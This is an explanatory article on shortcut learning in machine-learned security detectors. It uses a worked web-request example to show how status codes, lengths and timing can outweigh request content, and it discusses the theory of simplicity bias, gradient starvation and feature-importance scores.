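# Shortcut reliance in learned detectors: when lengths, timing and status codes outweigh the content being inspected

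## What a detector is given and what counts as a shortcut

In machine learning, a detector is a program that decides whether an input contains something its builders are looking for, such as an attack, a piece of malware or a disease. The builders collect past cases, label each one with the right answer, and run a training algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The algorithm may find a rule they did not expect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned little about pneumonia; it identified the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

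A rule of this sort is a shortcut. Shortcuts are easy to learn in computer security because its records contain so much besides the text or bytes being inspected, such as the message length, the connection's duration, the port and the server's response.

### What a web-request detector receives

A web request is the message a browser or other program sends to a server to fetch a page or submit data. Attackers can hide commands in it. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a login form, and a carelessly written site runs it. For a detector of such attacks, the text of the request is the intended content, the part of the input that the builders want the detector to judge. Any other value in the record is an auxiliary field.

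Machlica, Bartos and Sofka (2017), in *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic*, built such detectors from proxy logs, the records that a company's web gateway keeps of the requests passing through it. They were after infected machines contacting their controllers, and related traffic such as phishing and click fraud, much of it recognisable by scrambled strings in the web address (the URL). From each log line they computed up to 290 numbers, of these kinds:

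| Field in the log | What the detector receives | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| URL text (domain, path, query) | Character statistics, such as the share of digits or how common its three-letter sequences are | Intended content |
| Length of each URL part | Number of characters | Auxiliary |
| Flow duration | How long the connection lasted | Auxiliary |
| Bytes transferred | One count for each direction | Auxiliary |
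| Ports | Client port and server port | Auxiliary |
| User agent (the client software's name for itself) and MIME type (the format of the reply) | Only the length of each string | Auxiliary |
| HTTP status | The server's three-digit result code | Auxiliary |

Length is a borderline case because software computes it from the URL's text, yet two URLs of the same length can have nothing else in common. Machlica and colleagues deliberately included fields from outside the URL as "additional support" in telling malware from legitimate traffic.

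The content in such logs is often incomplete. A request can carry its data in the address (a GET request) or in a separate body (a POST request), and the proxy-log detectors had access only to the address. *FlowSH* (Durão, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in server logs. By default, the Apache web server logs the content of GET requests but not of POST requests, which carry much of what users type in, so the team had to add a logging module. Even when its content isn't logged, a POST request still has a duration, a byte count and a status code.

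The running example below depends on the HTTP status code, which the HTTP standard, as quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025), defines as a three-digit integer describing the result of the request. The first digit gives the class. According to IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, codes in the 100s are informational, the 200s mean success, and the 300s mean the client must take a further step. The 400s are client errors, where the request has bad syntax or the server cannot fulfil it, and the 500s are server errors, where the server fails on a request that looks valid. So the code depends on the server as much as on the request. The same malicious request may get a 404 (page not found) from a site that lacks the page it targets and a 200 from a site that has it.

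### Why a held-out test cannot expose a shortcut

Every training record needs a label, and labels usually come from a method that takes less work than reading each record closely. Machlica and colleagues labelled by domain. Once tools such as VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security products, gave them grounds to call a domain malicious, they labelled every request to it as malicious. They then trained a random forest of 40 decision trees, each of which applies a series of threshold tests to single fields, such as whether the duration is above a certain value. The forest flags a request when more than half of its trees classify it as malicious. This procedure gives the algorithm no information about which fields are the content and which are extras.

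Builders usually estimate how the rule will do on new cases by setting aside a random part of the records before training and scoring the rule on that part. This catches overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training records and fails on others. It does not catch shortcuts, because a random split gives both parts the same regularities, including the accidental ones.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location. A person would go by shape, but at least two other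 rules also fit the original pictures: going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would have fit any number of further pictures from the same source.

Suppose that training and test records both come from a distribution P over inputs x and labels y. The test score of a rule f estimates the probability, under P, that f(x) = y. If a second rule g agrees with f on everything P is likely to produce, the two get the same expected score, even if they disagree elsewhere. Only out-of-distribution data, gathered under conditions that differ from those of the training data, can separate them. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real use. Readers therefore can't tell from a high published accuracy on held-out records whether a detector学learned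 a shortcut or a sound rule.

Shortcut reliance is older than computers. In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans, shown around Germany by its owner, tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found in 1907 that the horse was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

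### Spurious correlation and leakage

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines shortcuts in terms of spurious correlations. Some subset of the input features is relevant, meaning that it solves the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that subset is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A shortcut is therefore a property of a trained model, and a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model doesn't use.

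They distinguish two origins of spurious correlations, using the task of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The first is a real link between background and label. Waterbirds do appear more often in front of water, and this link is spurious only because the task is to judge the bird. For a habitat classifier, the background would be the relevant part. The second origin is sampling. If every waterbird picture in a collection had a photographer's signature and no landbird picture did, the signature would predict the label perfectly in that collection and nowhere else. With detectors the problem comes mainly from sampling, and below, "spurious correlation" means only a link between a field and the label that comes from data collection rather than from the thing to be detected.

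Usage in the field is looser than this. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found four working meanings. For 44% of the papers, a correlation was spurious if it failed to generalise to unseen data, for 36% if it was irrelevant to the problem, for 28% if using it did harm, and for 18% if a human doing the same task would not use it (a paper could count more than once). The last meaning fits detectors poorly, since people build many of them to catch what an analyst would miss. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define the spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious, as with the signatures. Their objection seems right for detectors, because the strongest correlation in a dataset may be an accident of how the data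 was collected.

Leakage is a different fault that often produces the same symptoms. It occurs when a model is trained or tested with information it would not have in real use. For example, ModSecurity, a widely used web firewall, can apply rules at five points, which Red Hat's *Creating ModSecurity rules* lists as request headers, request body, response headers, response body and logging. A firewall that has to block a request at one of the first two points has no status code to use, because the server has not answered yet. If its builders train and test it on finished logs that include the code, the test score is for a detector that could not run at that point. A detector that reads the same logs an hour later can use the code without leakage.

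Leakage can also come from how records are split between training and test sets. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) examined a standard collection of network traffic, some of it sent through a VPN, that researchers use for the related task of identifying which application produced a packet. They reduced each flow, meaning the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection, to its source port, destination port and protocol. Averaged over the applications, 87% of these identifiers occurred in only one application, and 78% of packets belonged to such flows. Many studies split this kind of data packet by packet, so packets from one flow end up in both sets, and a model can then match a test packet to training packets from the same flow by port number alone. The 87% figure overstates how well ports identify applications in general, because most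 of the source ports in the collection are temporary numbers that an operating system assigns afresh for each connection. A match on one of these ports will not recur in the next recording, but the packet-by-packet test still counts it as a success.

### When an auxiliary field is legitimate evidence

Limiting a detector to the intended content is impossible for much of today's traffic. HTTPS encrypts a request on its way from browser to server, so a monitor on the network in between can see its length but cannot read it. The IETF (2024), which writes the internet's technical standards, states in its draft for the encryption protocol TLS that TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits, though the endpoints can pad their messages to obscure it. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) found that packet length is the strongest single signal in encrypted traffic, ahead of direction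 and timing. A detector in this position has to work from lengths, timing and packet headers.

Some attacks consist of an unusual number of packets or logins. Durão and colleagues cite earlier work that used flow records to find denial-of-service floods, which overwhelm a server with traffic, and the repeated logins of password guessing. In a flood, the detector should respond to the number of packets, and the text of any single request may be ordinary.

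Their own system uses auxiliary fields to select suspicious flows, then inspects the content to decide whether to raise an alarm. It first groups flows by features such as packet and byte counts and treats the small groups as suspicious, assuming that normal traffic is far more plentiful than attack-tool traffic and looks different. For the suspicious flows, it then fetches the matching lines of the server's log, which contain the decrypted text, and compares that text with known attacks.

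Whether an auxiliary field is a shortcut depends on why it correlates with the label, so using one is not in itself a fault in a detector. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for encrypted traffic, where a header field or a timing becomes a shortcut when it correlates with the label because of how the data was captured or because of a quirk of the protocol. One of its examples is the TCP timestamp, a clock value that machines can include in packet headers. In some datasets the timestamp identifies mobile apps almost by itself, but it stops working once devices randomise the value or switch it off. Cherepanov and colleagues describe how such correlations arise. If a team records all the traffic of one application in one week, on one machine, then the date and the machine's settings come to predict the application.

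To identify a shortcut, Wang and colleagues look for three signs together: a strong statistical association with the label, no plausible causal or protocol reason for it, and fragile behaviour in other environments. The association is easy to compute, but every good feature has it too. Judging whether there is a plausible reason takes knowledge of the subject, and people can disagree about it. Testing for fragility requires data from other environments, which the builders of a detector often lack.

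### A running example

Suppose a company trains a detector on 10,000 logged requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. The server returned an error code for 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless requests. A suspicious text pattern, such as a fragment of database code, appears in 70% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests. Within each class the two signals are independent, so an attack with the pattern is as likely to draw an error as an attack without it. The number of attacks with both signals is therefore 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 630. The other counts are calculated the same way and rounded to whole requests.

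| Signals present | Attacks | Harmless requests | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error code and suspicious text | 630 | 2 | 632 |
| Error code only | 270 | 178 | 448 |
| Suspicious text only | 70 | 88 | 158 |
| Neither | 30 | 8,732 | 8,762 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

These counts could have arisen in two ways, and which one is true cannot be determined by any calculation on the table. The company may have produced its attacks by running a scanning tool against a test site that lacked most of the pages the tool requests. In that case the 90% reflects the test site, and the error code is a spurious signal. Alternatively, real attackers may be probing the company's live site blindly and getting errors most of the time. They will go on doing so, which makes the error code decent evidence of an attack.

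Three measures describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of true cases that it flags; the attacks it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here they are for two very simple detectors, each of which looks at one signal:

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
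| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag if the server returned an error | 900 | 180 | 90% | 2% | 83% |
| Flag if the text is suspicious | 700 | 90 | 70% | 1% | 89% |

The error rule gets 97.2% of all requests right and the text rule 96.1%. Held-out requests from the same log would give nearly the same figures, so under either history, a company that picked its detector by accuracy on such a test would pick the error rule.

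Precision, unlike recall and the false-positive rate, depends on how common attacks are. If only 100 of the 10,000 requests were attacks, the error rule would still have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, but it would flag 90 attacks and 198 harmless requests, so its precision would drop to 31%. Calculating recall and the false-positive rate also requires the true number of attacks, which nobody knows in a live network, so Machlica and colleagues reported precision. One of their detectors flagged 1,234 infected users correctly and 134 users wrongly in a population of about 350,000. About one in ten flagged users was a false alarm, even though the false-positive rate was only 0.04% if the detector found every infected user, or 0.08% if half the population was infected.

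## Why training favours the easier field, and what errors follow

### When the shortcut is the best available rule

The company in the running example would be right to pick the error rule, judging by its own data. The signals have only four combinations, so the company can find the most accurate rule directly by giving each combination the label that occurs with it more often.

| Signals present | Attacks | Harmless requests | Share that are attacks | Best decision |
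| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error code and suspicious text | 630 | 2 | 99.7% | Flag |
| Error code only | 270 | 178 | 60.3% | Flag |
| Suspicious text only | 70 | 88 | 44.3% | Do not flag |
| Neither | 30 | 8,732 | 0.3% | Do not flag |

These are the same decisions the error rule makes, so the text never changes one. No detector that receives only these two signals can get more than 97.2% of such requests right. When suspicious text is present, it is stronger evidence of an attack than an error code is. It is 70 times as common in attacks as in harmless requests, while error codes are 45 times as common. But 30% of attacks lack suspicious text, and only 10% lack an error code. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, one reason models learn shortcuts is that the relevant features are sometimes noisier than the spurious ones, as they are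 here.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the idea by two conditions. In training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it does not. The error code meets the first condition, since 3.3% of all requests without suspicious text are attacks, but 60.3% of those that drew an error are. The second condition is stricter than necessary, because a field can keep some of its information at a new site and still ruin the detector, as the last part of this section shows.

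D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call failures of this sort structural, because the best predictor on the training data has to include the spurious link. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink improved the predictions, perhaps because the doctors knew things that the photograph did not show. In use, however, the classifier would run before any doctor had judged the lesion. A better training algorithm would not have helped, because the ordinary one had already found the best predictor on the training data.

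### Many rules with the same score

In other tasks, the content alone determines the label. If analysts labelled every request by reading its text, a model that classified the text as well as they did would make no mistakes, and the status code would add no useful information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call such content a perfect stable feature. Their example is hair colour in a photograph of a face, where the photograph contains everything a model needs. Models trained on such tasks still pick up shortcuts, which the statistical argument does not explain.

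Part of the explanation is underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Held-out performance is the only basis for selection, so nothing in the procedure favours a model that uses the content. The stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues is a small case of this, since shape, location and pixel count all fitted the pictures.

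If training leaves a model underspecified, models trained in the same way can fail differently in real use. On the structural account, where the only problem is a conflict between the training data and real use, they should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so modellers keep only one from each cluster. The team built 1,000 models, each with a different choice of variants. All did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so models that did better on British participants were barely more likely to do better on the others.

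The arbitrary choice can be as small as a random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Their accuracies on the standard test were all close to 75.9%, with a spread of about 0.1 points. The team reports that models this similar can still encode different shortcuts.

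Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define the degree of underspecification as the fraction, by volume, of an architecture's possible models that fit the training and validation data well but disagree with one another on out-of-distribution data. They conclude that accuracy on data from the training source cannot identify which model will work elsewhere without an added assumption, such as that labels refer to a bird and not to its background.

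This explains why the data cannot rule out a shortcut, but not why training so often produces a detector that relies on one. If the choice were arbitrary, training should sometimes produce a detector that relies on the content instead.

### Simplicity and availability

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial datasets to measure how strong it is. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using only that feature. Their simplest feature needs a single threshold, while in the complex ones the two classes alternate in bands, so a model has to place a threshold between every two neighbouring bands.

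In one dataset, one simple feature and many five-band features each predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling it reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the others left it unchanged. This held even when there were 249 five-band features. The networks could learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the simple feature was removed.

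Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and kept complex features that could give 100%. The networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95% on held-out data. Unlike reliance on the error code in the running example, this is a failure of training, because the shortcut lowers accuracy even on data from the same source.

They proved less than they observed. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The data has one simple feature, one three-band feature and noise, and training uses the hinge loss, a penalty that drops to zero once an example is classified correctly by a set margin. With d inputs, the final weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded one. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural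 Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a general definition of the bias for networks of this depth and showed that it occurs in them.

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than a simple boundary. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input, from its predictivity, the probability that it alone gives the right label. In their artificial data, a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature was right no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut, so they measured only the reliance beyond that level. Networks relied too much on the shortcut when both features were equally predictive.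 With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and this preference was stronger in deeper networks.

Their theory quantifies the trade-off between the two properties. Suppose each feature has a normal distribution with variance 1 around +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and its amplification is a. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is then more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The worse feature therefore needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of the better one to outweigh it. This result is approximate because it assumes a very wide network and little spread within each class, and uses a simplified formula for the ReLU.

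Hermann and colleagues also tested photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. When they shrank the background, removed patches of it or took away its colour, a standard image network became better at classifying birds shown against the wrong background. The background's availability was therefore part of the reason the network relied on it. None of these studies tested web logs, but a similar effect is plausible there, because a status code is a single number in its own column, while a model must combine many characters to recognise an attack in the text.

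### Gradient starvation

The third mechanism explains how learning one field can stop the learning of another. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For classifiers the usual loss is the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. Let y be +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless request, and let f(x) be the model's score, with positive scores meaning "attack". The loss on one request is

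ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

Take the simplest model for the running example, f(x) = b + w₁s + w₂t, where s is 1 if the server returned an error and t is 1 if the text is suspicious. The gradient for the text weight w₂ is

∂ℓ/∂w₂ = −y·t / (1 + e^(y·f(x)))

The size of this gradient depends on the margin y·f(x), which measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. For a request with suspicious text, the size is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Every field contributes to the margin, so a request that already has a large margin because of its status code barely changes the text weight, however blatant its text.

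In the running example, fitting the status code reduces the pull on the text weight but does not remove it. At the start all weights are zero and every request with suspicious text has a factor of 0.5, so the total pull on the text weight is (630 + 70 − 2 − 88) × 0.5 = 305. Once the model has fitted the status code as well as it can without the text, it gives an attack probability of 83% to requests with an error and 1.1% to the others. Each request's factor equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The 630 attacks with both signals therefore contribute 630 × 0.167 = 105, down from 315. The 70 attacks with suspicious text only, which the model gets wrong, contribute 69. The harmless requests subtract about 3, which leaves roughly 170.

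The text weight keeps growing because the status code is wrong on 280 requests, so a model of this form learns both weights if it trains for long enough. If the code had matched the label on every request, all the factors would have shrunk towards zero and the text weight would have stopped growing.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, generalised the term to mean that making one feature stronger reduces the trained model's response to another. They proved that, in a two-class task with the logistic loss, this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof applies in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an approximation that treats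 the output of a very wide network as a linear function of its weights.

They demonstrated this with a network of 500 hidden units trained to classify points in a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the classes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a line could just separate them along the horizontal axis, and the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and common safeguards against overfitting made no difference. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful if the dominant feature stays reliable in use, because it keeps the model from learning weaker features that would only lead to overfitting.

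### Linear models, timing and the amount of data

The theorems conflict on linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias. Puli and colleagues, also in 2023, proved that a linear model can depend more on a shortcut than on a feature that predicts the label perfectly. In their experiment, the model received a perfect feature, a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 columns of noise. After training on 1,000 examples, it classified them all correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

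This happens because the logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that put every training example at least a fixed margin on the correct side. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it fits about 900 examples. The model can then use noise to fit the other 100 or so, in effect memorising them, and this requires smaller weights overall than using the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples.

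Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that the preference for large margins is the only major cause. They analysed linear networks on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that carry the shortcut. The shortcut still dominated when they used squared-error loss, which doesn't reward ever larger margins. In the simplest case, the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, and a cluster with a share π of the data gets a weight of size π / (σ² + π), where σ² is the variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each. If σ² is 1, the large clusters get weights of 0.31 and the small ones 0.05. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The bias is much smaller when the clusters are tight, which explains much of the disagreement with Hermann and colleagues, who assumed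 a small spread. Clusters in real traffic are seldom that tight, so a linear detector is probably not safe from shortcuts.

Researchers agree more about early training. Lim and colleagues show that in the NTK regime the error along each feature shrinks exponentially, and faster for shortcut features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early advantage for shortcut features under a different model of the data.

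LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss, without such approximations. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input matches the label in all but a small fraction λ of cases. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The resulting large margins then suppress the learning of the true rule, through the same factor as in the gradient above. The trained network is right on nearly all examples where the third input matches the label and wrong on nearly all others, even though it receives enough data to have learned the true rule if the third input had been absent.

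That theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When λ was fixed and large enough, simulated networks did learn the true rule later, but they also kept the shortcut. In an idealised single-unit version, the true rule grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 if the shortcut fails in one case out of ten and 0.014 if it fails in one out of a thousand. For a detector, this suggests that the training records in which the easy field is wrong matter far more than their number would indicate.

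The outcome late in training is less settled. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that it depends on how many examples go into each update. In their analysis, updates computed on the full dataset favour the shortcut, and updates on small random batches favour the core feature. In their experiment with coloured digits, networks learned colour first and shape later, and smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on random batches, but it ended up relying on the shortcut. Both results can be true, because the theorem requires very large batches and an almost perfect shortcut, while Li and colleagues assume a squared-error loss and a network that already contains separate parts for the two features. That last assumption is strong, and it is too early to treat batch size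 as a remedy.

More data may help in some cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counted as the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. A complex feature shortens this total only once the dataset is large enough. In the running example, describing a label takes an average of 0.149 bits when the status code is known, and 0.090 bits when it is also known whether the text is suspicious. If the text pattern took 5,000 extra bits to describe, using it would shorten the total after about 84,000 requests. But where the easy field already predicts every label, the text saves no bits, however much more data is collected from the same source.

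### The running example as a decision tree

These theorems are about linear models and neural networks. Machlica and colleagues' detectors were forests of decision trees, which learn without gradients but have a bias of their own. The usual algorithm grows a tree greedily, choosing at each step the split that most reduces the mixing of classes. Mixing is commonly measured by the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of attacks in a group. This equals the probability that two requests drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. For all 10,000 requests it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.180.

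| Group after the split | Requests | Share of attacks (p) | Gini impurity | Share of requests × impurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error code | 1,080 | 0.833 | 0.278 | 0.0300 |
| No error code | 8,920 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.0198 |
| Suspicious text | 790 | 0.886 | 0.202 | 0.0159 |
| No suspicious text | 9,210 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.0580 |

Splitting on status lowers the impurity by 0.130, to 0.0300 + 0.0198 = 0.050. Splitting on text lowers it by 0.106, to 0.0159 + 0.0580 = 0.074, so the algorithm splits on status first.

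The tree then splits both branches on text, producing the four combinations in the table at the start of this section. If it flags a request when more than half of the training requests in that group were attacks, it flags only the two groups with an error code. The text splits reduce the impurity further, so the text can have a nonzero importance score even though it changes no decision.

The text does matter at other thresholds. If the company sets the threshold at 40%, so that it flags every group in which more than 40% of requests were attacks, the tree also flags requests whose only signal is suspicious text. It then catches 970 of the 1,000 attacks and raises 268 false alarms instead of 180. If the company sets the threshold at 70%, the tree flags only requests with both signals.

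Scaling up a field's values makes no difference to a decision tree, because the split threshold scales with them. But features that are informative only in combination are a problem. If a request were malicious when it contained exactly one of two words, and all four combinations were equally common, splitting on either word alone would not reduce impurity. A greedy algorithm would instead split on any auxiliary field with even a weak link to the label.

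### From the shortcut to missed attacks and false alarms

Suppose the company now installs the tree on a busy live site, where 100 of every 10,000 requests are attacks. These attackers know which pages exist, so only 30% of their requests get an error. The site has many broken links, so 8% of harmless requests also get an error. The text pattern still appears in 70% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests.

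With its threshold at one half, the tree catches 100 × 0.30 = 30 attacks and raises 9,900 × 0.08 = 792 false alarms. The text rule would catch 70 attacks with 99 false alarms. The error code is still evidence of an attack, since it is almost four times as common in attacks as in harmless requests.

The two changes cause different errors. If only the attackers had changed, the tree would have missed 70 attacks and raised 198 false alarms. If only the site had changed, it would have missed 10 attacks and raised 792 false alarms. When a detector uses only one field, its recall is the share of attacks that have the telltale value, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that have it. It therefore misses more attacks when the value becomes rarer among attacks, and raises more false alarms when the value becomes more common among harmless requests.

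Most detectors use several fields, and the rule extends to them. Let a be the share of attacks with the telltale value. Let r₁ be the share of those attacks that the detector flags, and r₀ the share that it flags among attacks without the value. Then

recall = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

If a changes to a′ while everything else about the attacks stays the same, recall changes by (a′ − a)(r₁ − r₀). The first factor is how much conditions have changed, and the second is how much the detector relies on the field. The false-positive rate follows the same formula, with the corresponding shares of harmless requests. On a held-out test the first factor is zero, so even heavy reliance on the field changes neither rate.

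With the tree's three possible thresholds, the same shortcut leads to quite different errors:

| Flag a request if it has | Recall, before and after the move | False-positive rate, before and after | Attacks caught out of 100 | False alarms out of 9,900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both signals (threshold 70%) | 63%, 21% | 0.02%, 0.08% | 21 | 8 |
| An error code (threshold 50%) | 90%, 30% | 2%, 8% | 30 | 792 |
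| Either signal (threshold 40%) | 97%, 79% | 3.0%, 8.9% | 79 | 883 |
| Suspicious text (no shortcut) | 70%, 70% | 1%, 1% | 70 | 99 |

A detector that flags an attack only when both the content and the shortcut indicate one fails mostly by missing attacks. If either signal is enough, the detector keeps most of its recall and fails mostly by raising false alarms. A detector that relies on the shortcut alone both misses attacks and raises false alarms.

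The errors reverse when the field marks the harmless class. If all the harmless training traffic came through one port, a detector may learn to treat anything on that port as harmless. It will then miss attackers who use that port and raise false alarms when ordinary traffic moves to another.

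## How importance scores are computed and where they mislead

A builder who suspects that a detector relies on the status code can compute an importance score for each field and rank the fields. The score measures how much the model's predictions or accuracy depend on that field. Four kinds of score are common, and they measure different things. For the tree in the running example, the text's share of the total importance ranges from zero to about a third, depending on which score is used.

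### Four scores and their formulas

Impurity importance applies to decision trees and forests. Suppose a split divides n_t of the n training records into a left group of n_L and a right group of n_R, and let G be the Gini impurity of each group. The split lowers the total impurity by

Δ = (n_t·G_t − n_L·G_L − n_R·G_R) / n

A field's impurity importance is the sum of Δ over all splits that use it, averaged over the trees if there are several. It measures how much the field helped the algorithm sort the training records while building the tree. Computing the score takes almost no extra work because the algorithm has already calculated every Δ.

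Permutation importance tests a finished model. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 along with random forests. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it as

VI_j = Σ_i [ L(y_i, f(x_i^(π,j))) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ]

Here L is the loss for a prediction, and x_i^(π,j) is record i with its value of field j replaced by another record's value in a random shuffle. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, dividing the score by the number of records gives the drop in accuracy. The score estimates how much worse this model would do if field j stopped carrying information.

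Drop-and-retrain importance compares two models. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) traces it to work by Lei and colleagues in 2018, who called it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The builder trains a second model f₋ⱼ without field j and computes

LOCO_j = average loss of f₋ⱼ − average loss of f

This is the accuracy that the builder would give up by never using the field.

A SHAP value explains a single prediction. It comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when the fields in a set S have the values in this record and the others take values from background data. With p fields, the SHAP value of field j is

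φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of fields that exclude j. The factor in front makes this an average over the orders in which one could add the fields. The values for one record add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so each value states how far a field moved this prediction. To rank fields for a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute values over many records.

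### The scores of the example tree

The tree's first split gives status an importance of 0.130 (90% of the total), and the later splits on text give text 0.014 (10%). The 10% is a poor measure of how informative the text is, since a split on text alone would have lowered the impurity by 0.106. The split on status had already removed most of the impurity that text could have removed. A tree forced to split on text first would end with the same four groups and make the same decisions, yet text would get 73% of the importance.

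Shuffling the status column still leaves 10.8% of requests with an error code, but assigns those codes at random. At a threshold of one half, the tree then flags 10.8% of attacks and the same share of harmless requests. Its accuracy falls 15.8 points, from 97.2% to 81.4%. Shuffling the text doesn't change the accuracy, because the text never affects a decision at this threshold.

If the company drops the status column and retrains, it gets the text rule, which is 96.1% accurate, a loss of only 1.1 points. The 15.8-point drop from shuffling therefore overstates how much accuracy the company would lose without the status code. Shuffling makes the tree less accurate than a detector that never flags anything, which would be right 90% of the time.

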